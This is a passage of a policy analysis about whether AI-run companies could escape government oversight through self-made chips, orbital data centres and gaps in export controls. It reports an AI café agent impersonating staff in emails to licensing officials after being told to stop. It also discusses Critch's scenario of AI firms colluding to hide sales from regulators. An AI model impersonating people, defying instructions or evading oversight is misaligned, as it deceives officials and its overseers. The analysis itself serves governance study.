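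Data centres in orbit would have no neighbours, and they would run on solar panels, so they would not need a grid connection or a fuel supply. SpaceX plans to start launching an AI satellite called Starmind in 2027. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio transmissions, to approve up to a million satellites for orbital data centres. SpaceX would not have to buy launches from another company, since by its own figures its Falcon rockets carry 80–90% of all mass sent to orbit.

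For now, orbital computing is a small and expensive alternative to data centers on the ground. Musk described Starmind as a redesigned Nvidia 72-processor rack, so the first orbital computers will still depend on Nvidia and TSMC. If each satellite drew about 200 kilowatts, SpaceX would need 7,000 of them to match the capacity it had on the ground in June. It has about 10,200 communications satellites in orbit after seven years of launches. Musk expects the much larger Starship rocket to raise SpaceX's launch capacity from 2,500 tons a year to more than a million, but as of August, Starship had not put an operational satellite in orbit.

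An orbital data centre would weaken physical inspection more than any other part of the plan, because officials can't walk into a satellite or unplug it. They could still inspect it before launch, and they could act against the ground stations that send it work and receive the results. SpaceX, an American company, would also need a launch site. Space is one of the few industries where international law requires the state to supervise. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government must authorise and continually supervise what its private companies do in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

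### How far SpaceX is from an autonomous AI enterprise

People run SpaceX, and Terafab is Musk's project. Musk has unusual control over the company because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. They let him choose most of the board, and according to the June filing, he can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Human executives set the company's spending priorities and explained them to analysts in August. On Bohnsack and de Wet's scale, SpaceX's AI probably supports decisions and leads some routine work, but nobody has shown that it decides where to invest.

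Musk's concentrated control makes one part of oversight easier, because a court that wanted the company to stop doing something would know whose order would stop it. An autonomous AI enterprise might have no such person. In other respects Musk's position resembles that of an AI-run company, because he can commit tens of billions of dollars to a factory that outside investors consider doubtful and continue when a more cautious board would stop. If AI systems took over his role, they would have the same freedom, as well as control of the factory.

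The group has a project to replace a company's staff with AI. Musk announced it in August 2025 under the name Macrohard, a joke about Microsoft, and called it "a purely AI software company". He reasoned that AI should be able to simulate a software company completely because such companies make no physical hardware. In March 2026 he presented Macrohard as a joint project of xAI and Tesla, in which AI operates a computer much as an office worker does, by watching the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. No business is yet known to run on it.

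By Musk's own argument for Macrohard, success there would not carry over easily to Terafab. A simulated software company can try a change and get the result immediately, but a wafer takes months to pass through a chip factory, and engineers find many faults only when it comes out. AI might still do much of a fab's design and planning work. Musk said in August that SpaceX would train Grok 5, due by the end of 2026, on all the data the company has ever produced, and he expects this to make it "by far the best engineer". But SpaceX's data come mainly from rockets and satellites, and the company has no data from running a fab for Grok to learn from.

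### American law and chips that stay at home

If Terafab succeeded, and SpaceX made a processor in Texas and installed it in Memphis, the export controls that have constrained Huawei would hardly apply. Every item in the United States is formally "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, but their licence requirements apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Moving a chip between two American sites is none of these, even if the same chip would need a licence to go to China.

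The regulations also give the US government no general power to stop Applied Materials from selling an etching machine to a factory in Texas. The US has more suppliers than any other country in this case, but its main legal tool for instructing them covers only foreign trade. The government would therefore need a different legal basis to use suppliers as leverage over a domestic company.

Export law would still affect some parts of the business. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so some foreign engineers might need licences to work on the most sensitive processes. This could matter to a new chipmaker that has to recruit people who have run advanced fabs, many of whom are in Taiwan and South Korea. Tesla might also need licences to ship cars or robots abroad if the chips inside were powerful enough.

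Under the federal law on commercial space launches, sending chips to orbit is not an export, and the export regulations have a matching exception. A Starmind satellite launched from Texas could therefore carry processors over dozens of countries without an export licence, even though shipping the same processors to those countries would require one. The company would still need a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio frequencies from the FCC.

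| Law | What brings it into play | Does it reach chips made and used at home by one owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Sending goods abroad, or releasing technology to a foreign national | Not the chips; possibly the hiring of foreign engineers |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A threat mainly from abroad, and property in which a foreigner has an interest | Generally no |
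| Defense Production Act | The needs of national defence, broadly defined | Yes, for information, inspection and priority orders |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, whoever made the chips |
| Clean Air Act | Pollution from the factory or its generators | Yes, but only to control pollution |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is the strongest of these. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others, and lets the government demand records and inspect premises when it needs the information to administer the act. President Biden's October 2023 order, which told cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, also used the act to make companies report large AI training runs. Anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a very large computing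 cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

Those three verbs would have covered a company that made every chip itself, because the duty did not depend on a sale. But President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finished the detailed rules and before any court decided whether the act authorized them. Critics thought that Congress had meant the act for managing defence production and that Biden was stretching it to regulate AI. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

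California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a firmer basis but requires less. Developers of the largest models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both duties apply regardless of who made or owns the hardware, but the law does not require developers to register their chips. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount SpaceX took in about every 17 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $7.8 billion.

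Newer proposals for controls inside the chip still focus on borders. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, so a chip that stayed in Texas would not have needed one. Congress could extend such a requirement to every advanced processor made in the United States. For a company with its own fab, the duty would have to fall on the manufacturer, since there would be no sale or export at which to check compliance.

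## Rented computing and the businesses that AI agents run today

AI agents make most of the decisions at only a few known businesses, all tiny compared with SpaceX, which people run. Two of the best documented are a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, opened both to see how agents behave with what it calls "real tools and real money". The agents choose stock, set prices and hire staff, but they don't own the computers they run on, so suppliers still have a lot of power over them.

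### A shop and a café

Andon Labs began with a vending machine and moved on to whole businesses. Each business has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents under it that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026).

The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Its agent, Luna, had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose to sell board games, tote bags and books about AI, and set the prices. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. It then made mistakes with the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

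The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini model. The café took in more than $5,700 between its opening in mid-April and early May, The Durango Herald reported, or about $200 to $300 a day. Less than $5,000 remained of its starting budget of just over $21,000. Most of what it had spent went on one-time setup costs, so the figures don't show whether the café can cover its wages and rent, but such low sales make it doubtful.

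Mona made some errors because it lacked information about the premises. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

In a more serious failure, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. Someone told it to stop, but it did so again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The stakes were low, but most oversight of companies assumes that the person named on a form really sent it.

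### What Andon Labs and Google supplied

Fortune reports that Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". That is roughly true of day-to-day business, but people at Andon Labs chose the kind of business, the city and the budget, so the agents have not reached the stage at which AI systems decide where to invest.

Andon Labs is also legally responsible for each business. It signed a three-year lease on the shop, as blooloop's *Andon Market* reports, and another on the café. It also supplied the money. Because no AI system has legal personhood, a person or company has to hold any bank account that an agent spends from. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the café. Human staff make the coffee, greet customers and fill the shelves. If the café broke Swedish food or employment law, officials would know whom to fine and which premises to visit.

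Andon Labs buys access for Mona to a finished model that Google runs, instead of renting chips, which puts it one step further down the supply chain than a cloud customer. If Google closed the account, Mona would stop working until Andon Labs connected it to another model. Several companies sell suitable models, so Google's power over the café is limited. A government that could instruct all of those companies would have much more power over it. Even then, a café's agent needs so little computing that a freely downloadable model on a modest machine might be enough, though it wouldn't work as well.

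### What a provider can see

In the ordinary course of business, a company that sells computing learns the name on a customer's contract, where the payments come from, which chips the customer uses and for how many hours. It can also see the pattern of use. Thousands of chips running at full load for weeks suggest that the customer is training a large model, while activity that rises in the morning and falls at night looks more like a model answering the public.

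A cloud provider usually can't see what customers use its computers for, because they often install their own software and encrypt their data. Many have good reasons to do this, such as medical confidentiality. Google can see more of what Mona does, because every question the agent sends to Gemini passes through Google's machines. Contracts and privacy law may still limit what Google's employees can read.

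A provider can measure how much computing a customer uses more easily than it can establish who the customer is. It deals with whoever signs the contract, which may be a subsidiary or a reseller. In Malaysia, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre owned by a third company, YTL, according to a New York Times report mentioned alongside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). YTL could know exactly how much electricity the chips used without knowing who was using them. A provider also sees only its own sales, so if a customer rents from several providers, none of them knows the total.

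An identity check does little if the computing provider carrying it out wants to hide the result. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### From customer checks to export licences

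In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, source of payment and contact details. These companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would only have had to show that they were American.

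The reports on AI training lost much of their legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order. The proposal also rested on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers, which is still in effect, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule under it.

The government has instead addressed the problem through export controls, which for years did not cover cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The Bureau concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia processor could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

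The Biden administration's last attempt at a wider system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau adopted a narrower policy, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires Chinese buyers of certain chips to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. By August the Bureau was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

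### The rule of November 2026

The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that the sender knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing, directly or through someone else, to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if the computing is for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

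"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A Nvidia B300 does 13,500 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, so its score is

13,500 × 4 = 54,000

and about 222 of them reach the threshold. That is a little over three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or roughly 760 of the older H100 chips. The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order was more than 100 times as high.

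The threshold is low for an AI developer but very high for a business like the café. A B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November, according to a price index quoted in The Business Times. At that price, a cluster at the threshold would cost about $14 million a year, and the café's entire starting budget would have paid for 13 hours of rental.

Computing counts towards the threshold if it comes from a single data centre or from several that share work over a network as if they were one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to check whether the Bureau would count their sites together and to consider commenting on the threshold, which the public can do until 19 January 2027.

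The duties fall on several kinds of company:

| Company | Situation | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Knows that a data centre will supply the listed companies above the threshold | Get a licence before sending the chips |
| Owner or operator of an overseas data centre | Starts supplying them above the threshold after the chips arrive | Get a licence for the new use |
| Data centre that already supplied them | Wants to continue | Get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions |
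| Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The buyer is not an American company or a subsidiary of one | Get a licence, whoever will use the chips |
| Foundry or packager | The chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence | Treat advanced chips as restricted, with fewer ways to show otherwise |

American companies can still receive chips in the five named countries without a licence, subject to monthly reporting, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Bureau will decide other applications case by case. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they buy.

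To comply, data centres, foundries and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. The United States has thus brought back part of the identity check it proposed in 2024, but only to find out whether a customer is Chinese or from another listed country. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American cloud companies in general.

### Gaps in the rule

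The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. American export law counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. But a seller who asks and gets a convincing false answer may not have broken the rule, and nobody may notice until the chips are running. The duty on data centres whose use changes later helps because it applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that took no part in the original sale.

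Online shops and social networks use recommender systems to choose what to show people, and the Bureau considers these systems harmless. The chips that run them can also train a language model, so an exemption for recommender systems depends on knowing what a customer is using the chips for. This is the information that providers find hardest to get, and they can't determine it from billing records.

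In the rule's official text, the licence covers sending chips abroad, moving them within a foreign country or changing their use there. Installing a chip in Texas is none of these, so a data centre in the United States that rents computing to a Chinese company appears to be outside the rule. Some summaries make the rule sound broader, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describes it as treating remote access as an export. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would extend export controls to remote access.

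For an autonomous AI enterprise, this rule's most important limit is that it tests for nationality. A company headquartered in Ohio could rent a million chips, and the rule would not require anyone to ask whether people or software had ordered them. The test would also be awkward to apply to a company with no human members. A provider can look for the headquarters of a company's ultimate parent, but a company governed by software may have no parent and no office beyond a registered address.

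To check such customers, a government would need a different rule that applied domestically and required identifying who was responsible for the account. A provider could require a named person to accept responsibility, then confirm this with them directly. Mona's emails to the licensing office suggest that a name typed into a form would not be enough.

### What happened at Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If development time depended only on computing, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing was abroad. This estimate is rough because researchers also need time for ideas and data, and a company short of computing can train a smaller model.

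This forecast comes from unnamed sources and concerns a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. Moonshot could still use amounts of computing below the threshold, and its providers could apply for licences. But the forecast is good evidence that a leading AI developer depends heavily on computing that a foreign government can cut off.

The effect on Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is harder to isolate. The new rule could delay its next flagship model from a planned November release until 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American AI companies had become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic can prevent this because they run their own models and decide who may use them, much as Google could close Mona's account. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model with a new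 design, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

Suppliers reacted well before the February deadline. AIAIAI.FYI, drawing on SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, as one would expect if Asian data centres had lost Chinese customers, though other factors also affect rental prices.

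SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may now train their models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run them. This would leave American officials with less influence over training, the stage that Sastry and colleagues considered easiest to oversee. An operator in Malaysia may want more Nvidia chips and so has reason to obey Washington, which has no such hold over operators in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips already in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts, slightly more than all the computing capacity SpaceX had in June 2026.

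Supporters of the rule could reply that influence over foreign data centres was worth little while the United States did not use it. Chinese developers had openly rented these chips to build models that competed with American ones. The case for allowing rental would be stronger with a system in which overseas providers reported large training runs and closed accounts on request. No such system existed before November, but the Bureau could create one by making reporting a condition of the licences.

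### When the company owns the servers

If Moonshot owned its overseas servers, no cloud provider could close its account. The November rule would still apply to any American chips in them, but officials would have to deal with Moonshot directly. A company that keeps its own servers in its home country doesn't have even that connection to a foreign regulator, and its own government can't get records from a cloud provider.

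| What a government wants | Company rents its computing | Company owns its servers |
|---|---|---|
| To know who has the chips | Provider's contract and identity check | Seller's record of the original buyer |
| To know how much it uses | Provider's billing records | Chip sales, electricity use and the company's own reports |
| To notice a new training run | Provider's usage records | Power monitoring or inspection |
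| To stop it | Provider suspends the account | An order to the company, or disconnection of the power |
| To limit its growth | Provider refuses more capacity | Chip seller, lender, grid operator or permit office refuses |

The biggest loss is the ability to stop one customer quickly. A provider can suspend an account within minutes, without affecting other customers, and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. Cutting the electricity to a building stops everything inside, including services that innocent customers may rely on, and a site with its own generators could keep running for a while. Officials would need stronger evidence to cut the power, and a court might want to see it first.

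A company that owns its servers still needs the agreement of outside parties, any of whom can refuse, before it can expand. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), a law firm's guide to data centre contracts, warns clients to plan for power that may not be available, permits not yet granted, construction delays and specialised equipment. Of these parties, the chip seller is the most useful to a government that wants to oversee AI, because it knows exactly what it has sold. A grid operator knows only how much power the site needs, and a permit office is mostly concerned with noise, water, exhaust and the like.

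Lenders have a different kind of influence. The banks that paused loans in Southeast Asia probably did so because a data centre that might lose its main customers is a bad risk, and they did not need an order from the US government. A lender can also require the borrower to provide regular accounts and keep its licences. But its influence ends when the borrower repays the loan, and it has none over a company that can build from its own profits.

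Apart from the grid connection, these powers mostly affect new data centres rather than those already running. The same is true of the Bureau's threat of "future export restrictions" against data centres that miss the February deadline. Such restrictions would be disastrous for an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business. An operator with enough chips for several years could take the risk, and one that made its own would be unaffected because it would no longer buy from Nvidia.

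## Whether AI labour could shorten the time integration takes

Every attempt at self-sufficiency in chips so far has relied on human engineers, who are scarce and slow to train. Soviet engineers needed years to copy each chip, and the Shenzhen laboratory could hardly have built its EUV prototype without people who had worked at ASML. An autonomous AI enterprise could put as many AI engineers on a problem as its computers could run. The timetables of earlier projects are therefore a poor guide to what such a company could do if a shortage of engineers held those projects back, but a better one if they mostly had to wait for factories, machines and test results.

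### Faster chip design

AI has already saved time in designing chips. OpenAI took its first processor, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Its AI models helped engineers explore designs, check them and improve the arithmetic circuits. A comparable chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis put Jalapeño's development at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI was about three or four times as fast as usual by its own count, but only about twice as fast by theirs. Not all of this speed came from AI, since OpenAI also relied on Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon.

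Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) similarly reports that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to under a year. It considers data the main barrier to further progress, because most real designs stay inside chip companies, where AI developers can't train on them. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best AI agent scored only 16.6% on a test released by Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents. ChipAgents made the test hard on purpose, so the score shows the room for improvement more than the usefulness of today's agents. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell design agents, but Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) explains that these still depend on the companies' older software. A company with unlimited AI designers would still need to license or replace that software.

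The harder stages of integration come after design, and faster design has not ended OpenAI's dependence on its suppliers. TSMC makes the company's Jalapeño chip on a 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip is not meant for training, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others (Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026)).

### Robots that build robots

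*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, argues that AI would eventually speed up physical production as well, in three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Staff might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them as they worked. Forethought guesses that this would double the output of the average worker, that better management would triple the output of the average firm, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. Multiplying these gives roughly a tenfold increase in physical output. The gain for advanced chips would probably be smaller, because TSMC and ASML are already among the best-run firms in their industries.

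In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories and machines that robots need. Forethought estimates in two ways how long the stock of robots would take to double:

- **From factories.** In 2022 American manufacturers added about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If they had made nothing but more buildings and machines, their capital would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could cut this to a year or less.
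- **From robots.** A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace could do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years, because the robots would also have to build new factories, and then shortens it to about a year, because AI would replace paid engineers and managers.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In the third stage, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought bases this estimate on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

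Both estimates for the second stage add everything up in dollars, which assumes that a dollar of output can become whatever machine the robots need next. But a food-processing plant can't make lithography mirrors.

### The input-output calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) deals with part of this problem by tracking what each industry buys from every other. The US government publishes these figures for about 400 industries, most recently for 2017. Other official data cover the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, replaced the human workers in these figures with robots and computers, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

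The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, it finds the fastest rate at which the supply of every good can grow together. For an economy with a single industry, the growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

where, for each dollar of yearly output, *a* is the cost of materials and parts, *d* is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and *k* is the value of the equipment in use. Suppose these are 50 cents, 10 cents and 70 cents. Then 40 cents of each dollar is left for new equipment, *g* is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 a year, and output doubles every 1.2 years.

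With many industries, *a*, *d* and *k* become tables of what each industry needs from the others (*A*, *D* and *K*), and *x* is a list of each industry's output:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Each industry's output becomes parts for other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, or new equipment. A computer searches for the mix of industries that allows the highest *g*. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the American economy today, and most consumer goods disappear.

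Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds obstacles one at a time, so each row of the table includes the obstacles in the rows above it. The series assumes that factories run day and night except for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
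| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy could not grow this fast at first because it makes too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double, then about two more to double again. The third part puts the doubling time at four to eight months if industries also switch to methods that suit cheap labour. This figure is more speculative, partly because it relies on an AI model's estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, which are not based on measurements.

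Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, thinks the work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder assumes AI that can do all human work and does not predict when it will arrive.

The economists Jones and Tonetti build their model of automation around "weak links", meaning that if every task is essential, the slowest one limits total output, however fast the rest become. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, those who had lost other jobs could move into it, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This reply works for tasks that many people can learn quickly, but it is less convincing for polishing EUV mirrors, because too few people know how to do it.

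### Copying what an economy already has

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested more specifically that production of advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. The author answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity could make up for long delivery times. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

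There is good reason to think one is. The figures group all semiconductors together, so a simple chip for a washing machine and an AI processor count as the same product. The calculation also leaves out foreign trade, so an EUV machine imported from the Netherlands counts as something the American machinery industry could make more of, although no American company can make one.

The calculation is about how fast an economy could multiply the abilities it already has. But a company that wants to do without its suppliers has to acquire abilities it lacks, as China is still trying to do with lithography despite its huge machinery industry. Binder's figures might be a reasonable guide to how fast an AI company could expand once it had a complete chip supply chain of its own, but they are much less useful for estimating how long it would take to get one.

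### Wafers, machines and know-how

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for a chip factory, argues that the later stages would speed up very little. Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, the author expects annual growth in advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14% to about 17–18% over the next two or three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of about five.

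Integration is slow mainly because engineers have to learn from real wafers, which can take months to finish. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no simulation predicts. Some faults appear only when a factory is running 1,000 wafers a day. Getting a leading-edge process to a good yield has usually taken one or two years. AI could analyse each batch in minutes, but if a new process needed eight rounds of testing at three months each, testing alone would take two years.

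AI could reduce the number of rounds of experiments. It could choose better experiments, run many side by side, and test some changes on wafers that go through only a few steps. But running more experiments at once requires more machines. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and customers typically wait 12 to 18 months for one.

The engineer calls the forecast a guess, and the post is careless in places. It gives ASML's output as both 65 EUV machines a quarter and 65 a year, but the company sold just under 50 in 2025. The forecast also covers only two or three years, which leaves little time for AI to improve the suppliers. Binder is far more optimistic about the same processes. The third part of his series starts with a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips and assumes that AI could cut most production cycles to a third of their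 length. Neither figure comes from a factory run by AI. A good test, suggested by the engineer, is whether AI helps ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

AI engineers would also have to learn things that nobody has written down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will automate software research before chip research, partly because chip researchers pass their skills from master to apprentice and do not work at AI companies. An AI company with its own fab could record its staff at work and train models on the recordings, but it would first have to hire skilled people. Once one AI system had learned a skill, every copy could use it, which would give the company an advantage over any human firm, where each new engineer has to learn the work afresh.

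### How quickly companies could make robots

Epoch AI's study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world's entire supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Companies could build robot factories in six to nine months in China, but would need two years or more in most Western countries.

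The study then supposes that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work, and that demand soars. It considers production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. These figures assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't build other robots. Forethought's argument depends on AI running the expansion and robots building robots, so the study is best read as a limit on production growth in the first few years.

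Robot production would limit the growth of a whole economy more than it would limit one company. If an AI company needed 100,000 robots (a guess) to build and maintain its plants, that would be less than a tenth of even the lowest 2030 production rate. The robots would help little inside the fab, where machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs. The Samsung engineer expects humanoids to raise a fab's output by less than 1%. Robots would be more useful for building factories and making parts. But Chinese companies are taking over much of the reducer business, and their suppliers and customers are often in the same industrial districts. An American company that replaced its technicians with robots might depend on China for the robots' spare parts.

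### A ten-year programme with faster engineers

Suppose human engineers would need ten years to build a complete chip supply chain, and that 60% of the time goes on engineering and 40% on building and testing. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the programme takes

10 × (0.6/10 + 0.4) = 4.6 years

The result depends heavily on how the ten years divide:

| Engineering share | Engineering 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
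|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 60% | 7.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 40% | 8.0 years | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 20% | 9.0 years | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |

The ten years, the shares and the tenfold speed-up are all guesses. ASML's long development of EUV does not help estimate the shares, because its engineers were designing, building and testing at the same time. There is slightly better evidence for the speed-up. If AI made all the engineering three times faster, which is a generous reading of the Jalapeño figures, the 60% case would take six years. But AI is improving quickly, so a programme that started in 2026 would have better AI engineers by 2028.

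Once engineering is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves little. In the 60% case, instant engineering would save only another seven months. Reducing the time for building and testing would help more. If AI also halved that time, by planning construction better and needing fewer rounds of wafers, the programme would take 2.6 years. It would take longer than the table suggests if the AI engineers produced designs faster than the fab could test them.

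AI labour could plausibly halve the time integration takes, and perhaps cut it further, but a company would still spend years constructing large buildings and waiting for machines. The Samsung engineer points out that outsiders can see fab construction and equipment orders years before the chips appear.

### Critch's production web

A group of AI-run companies might avoid most of this delay. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that first advises managers and then replaces them, up to the chief executive. Automated companies can make deals with each other faster than with human-run companies, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. No single company owns the whole supply chain,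 and none has to plan an escape from oversight, because companies that keep human managers fall behind their automated competitors.

AI systems could come to run the existing companies in the chip supply chain much faster than one company could integrate that chain. If they ran ASML, Zeiss, TSMC and the photoresist makers, each company would keep its machines and know-how, so nobody would have to spend years copying them. The timing would depend on how soon the owners handed over decisions. Huawei's alliance of Chinese suppliers has a similar structure, but people run its members and the Chinese government can overrule them.

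One objection is that the owners would take back control if the companies began to do harm. In Critch's story, the owners notice too late, when the companies' plants are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. That may be too pessimistic for chips, because a fab needs years of deliveries from several countries, which would give owners or governments many chances to step in.

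A production web would also leave governments with more leverage through suppliers than a single integrated company would. Its members would still sell to each other, so governments could regulate their contracts and shipments and give instructions to the sellers. An AI-run ASML would need a Dutch licence to export a machine, just as ASML does now, so the Dutch government would keep its leverage as long as the company obeyed the law.

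The danger is that several members might disobey together. If they all ran on copies of the same AI model, a fault that led one to hide a sale could also lead its customer to hide the purchase, and a regulator who compared their records would find they matched. But companies that shared a model would all depend on the developer that ran it, as the café in Stockholm depends on Google. That developer would be a new chokepoint, unless the members had their own copies and the computers to run them.

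## How much integration would be enough

A company can weaken a government's control over it without replacing every supplier. How many it has to replace depends on what it wants the computing for. Running a model it has already trained takes far fewer chips than keeping up with rivals that can buy them freely.

### The cases compared

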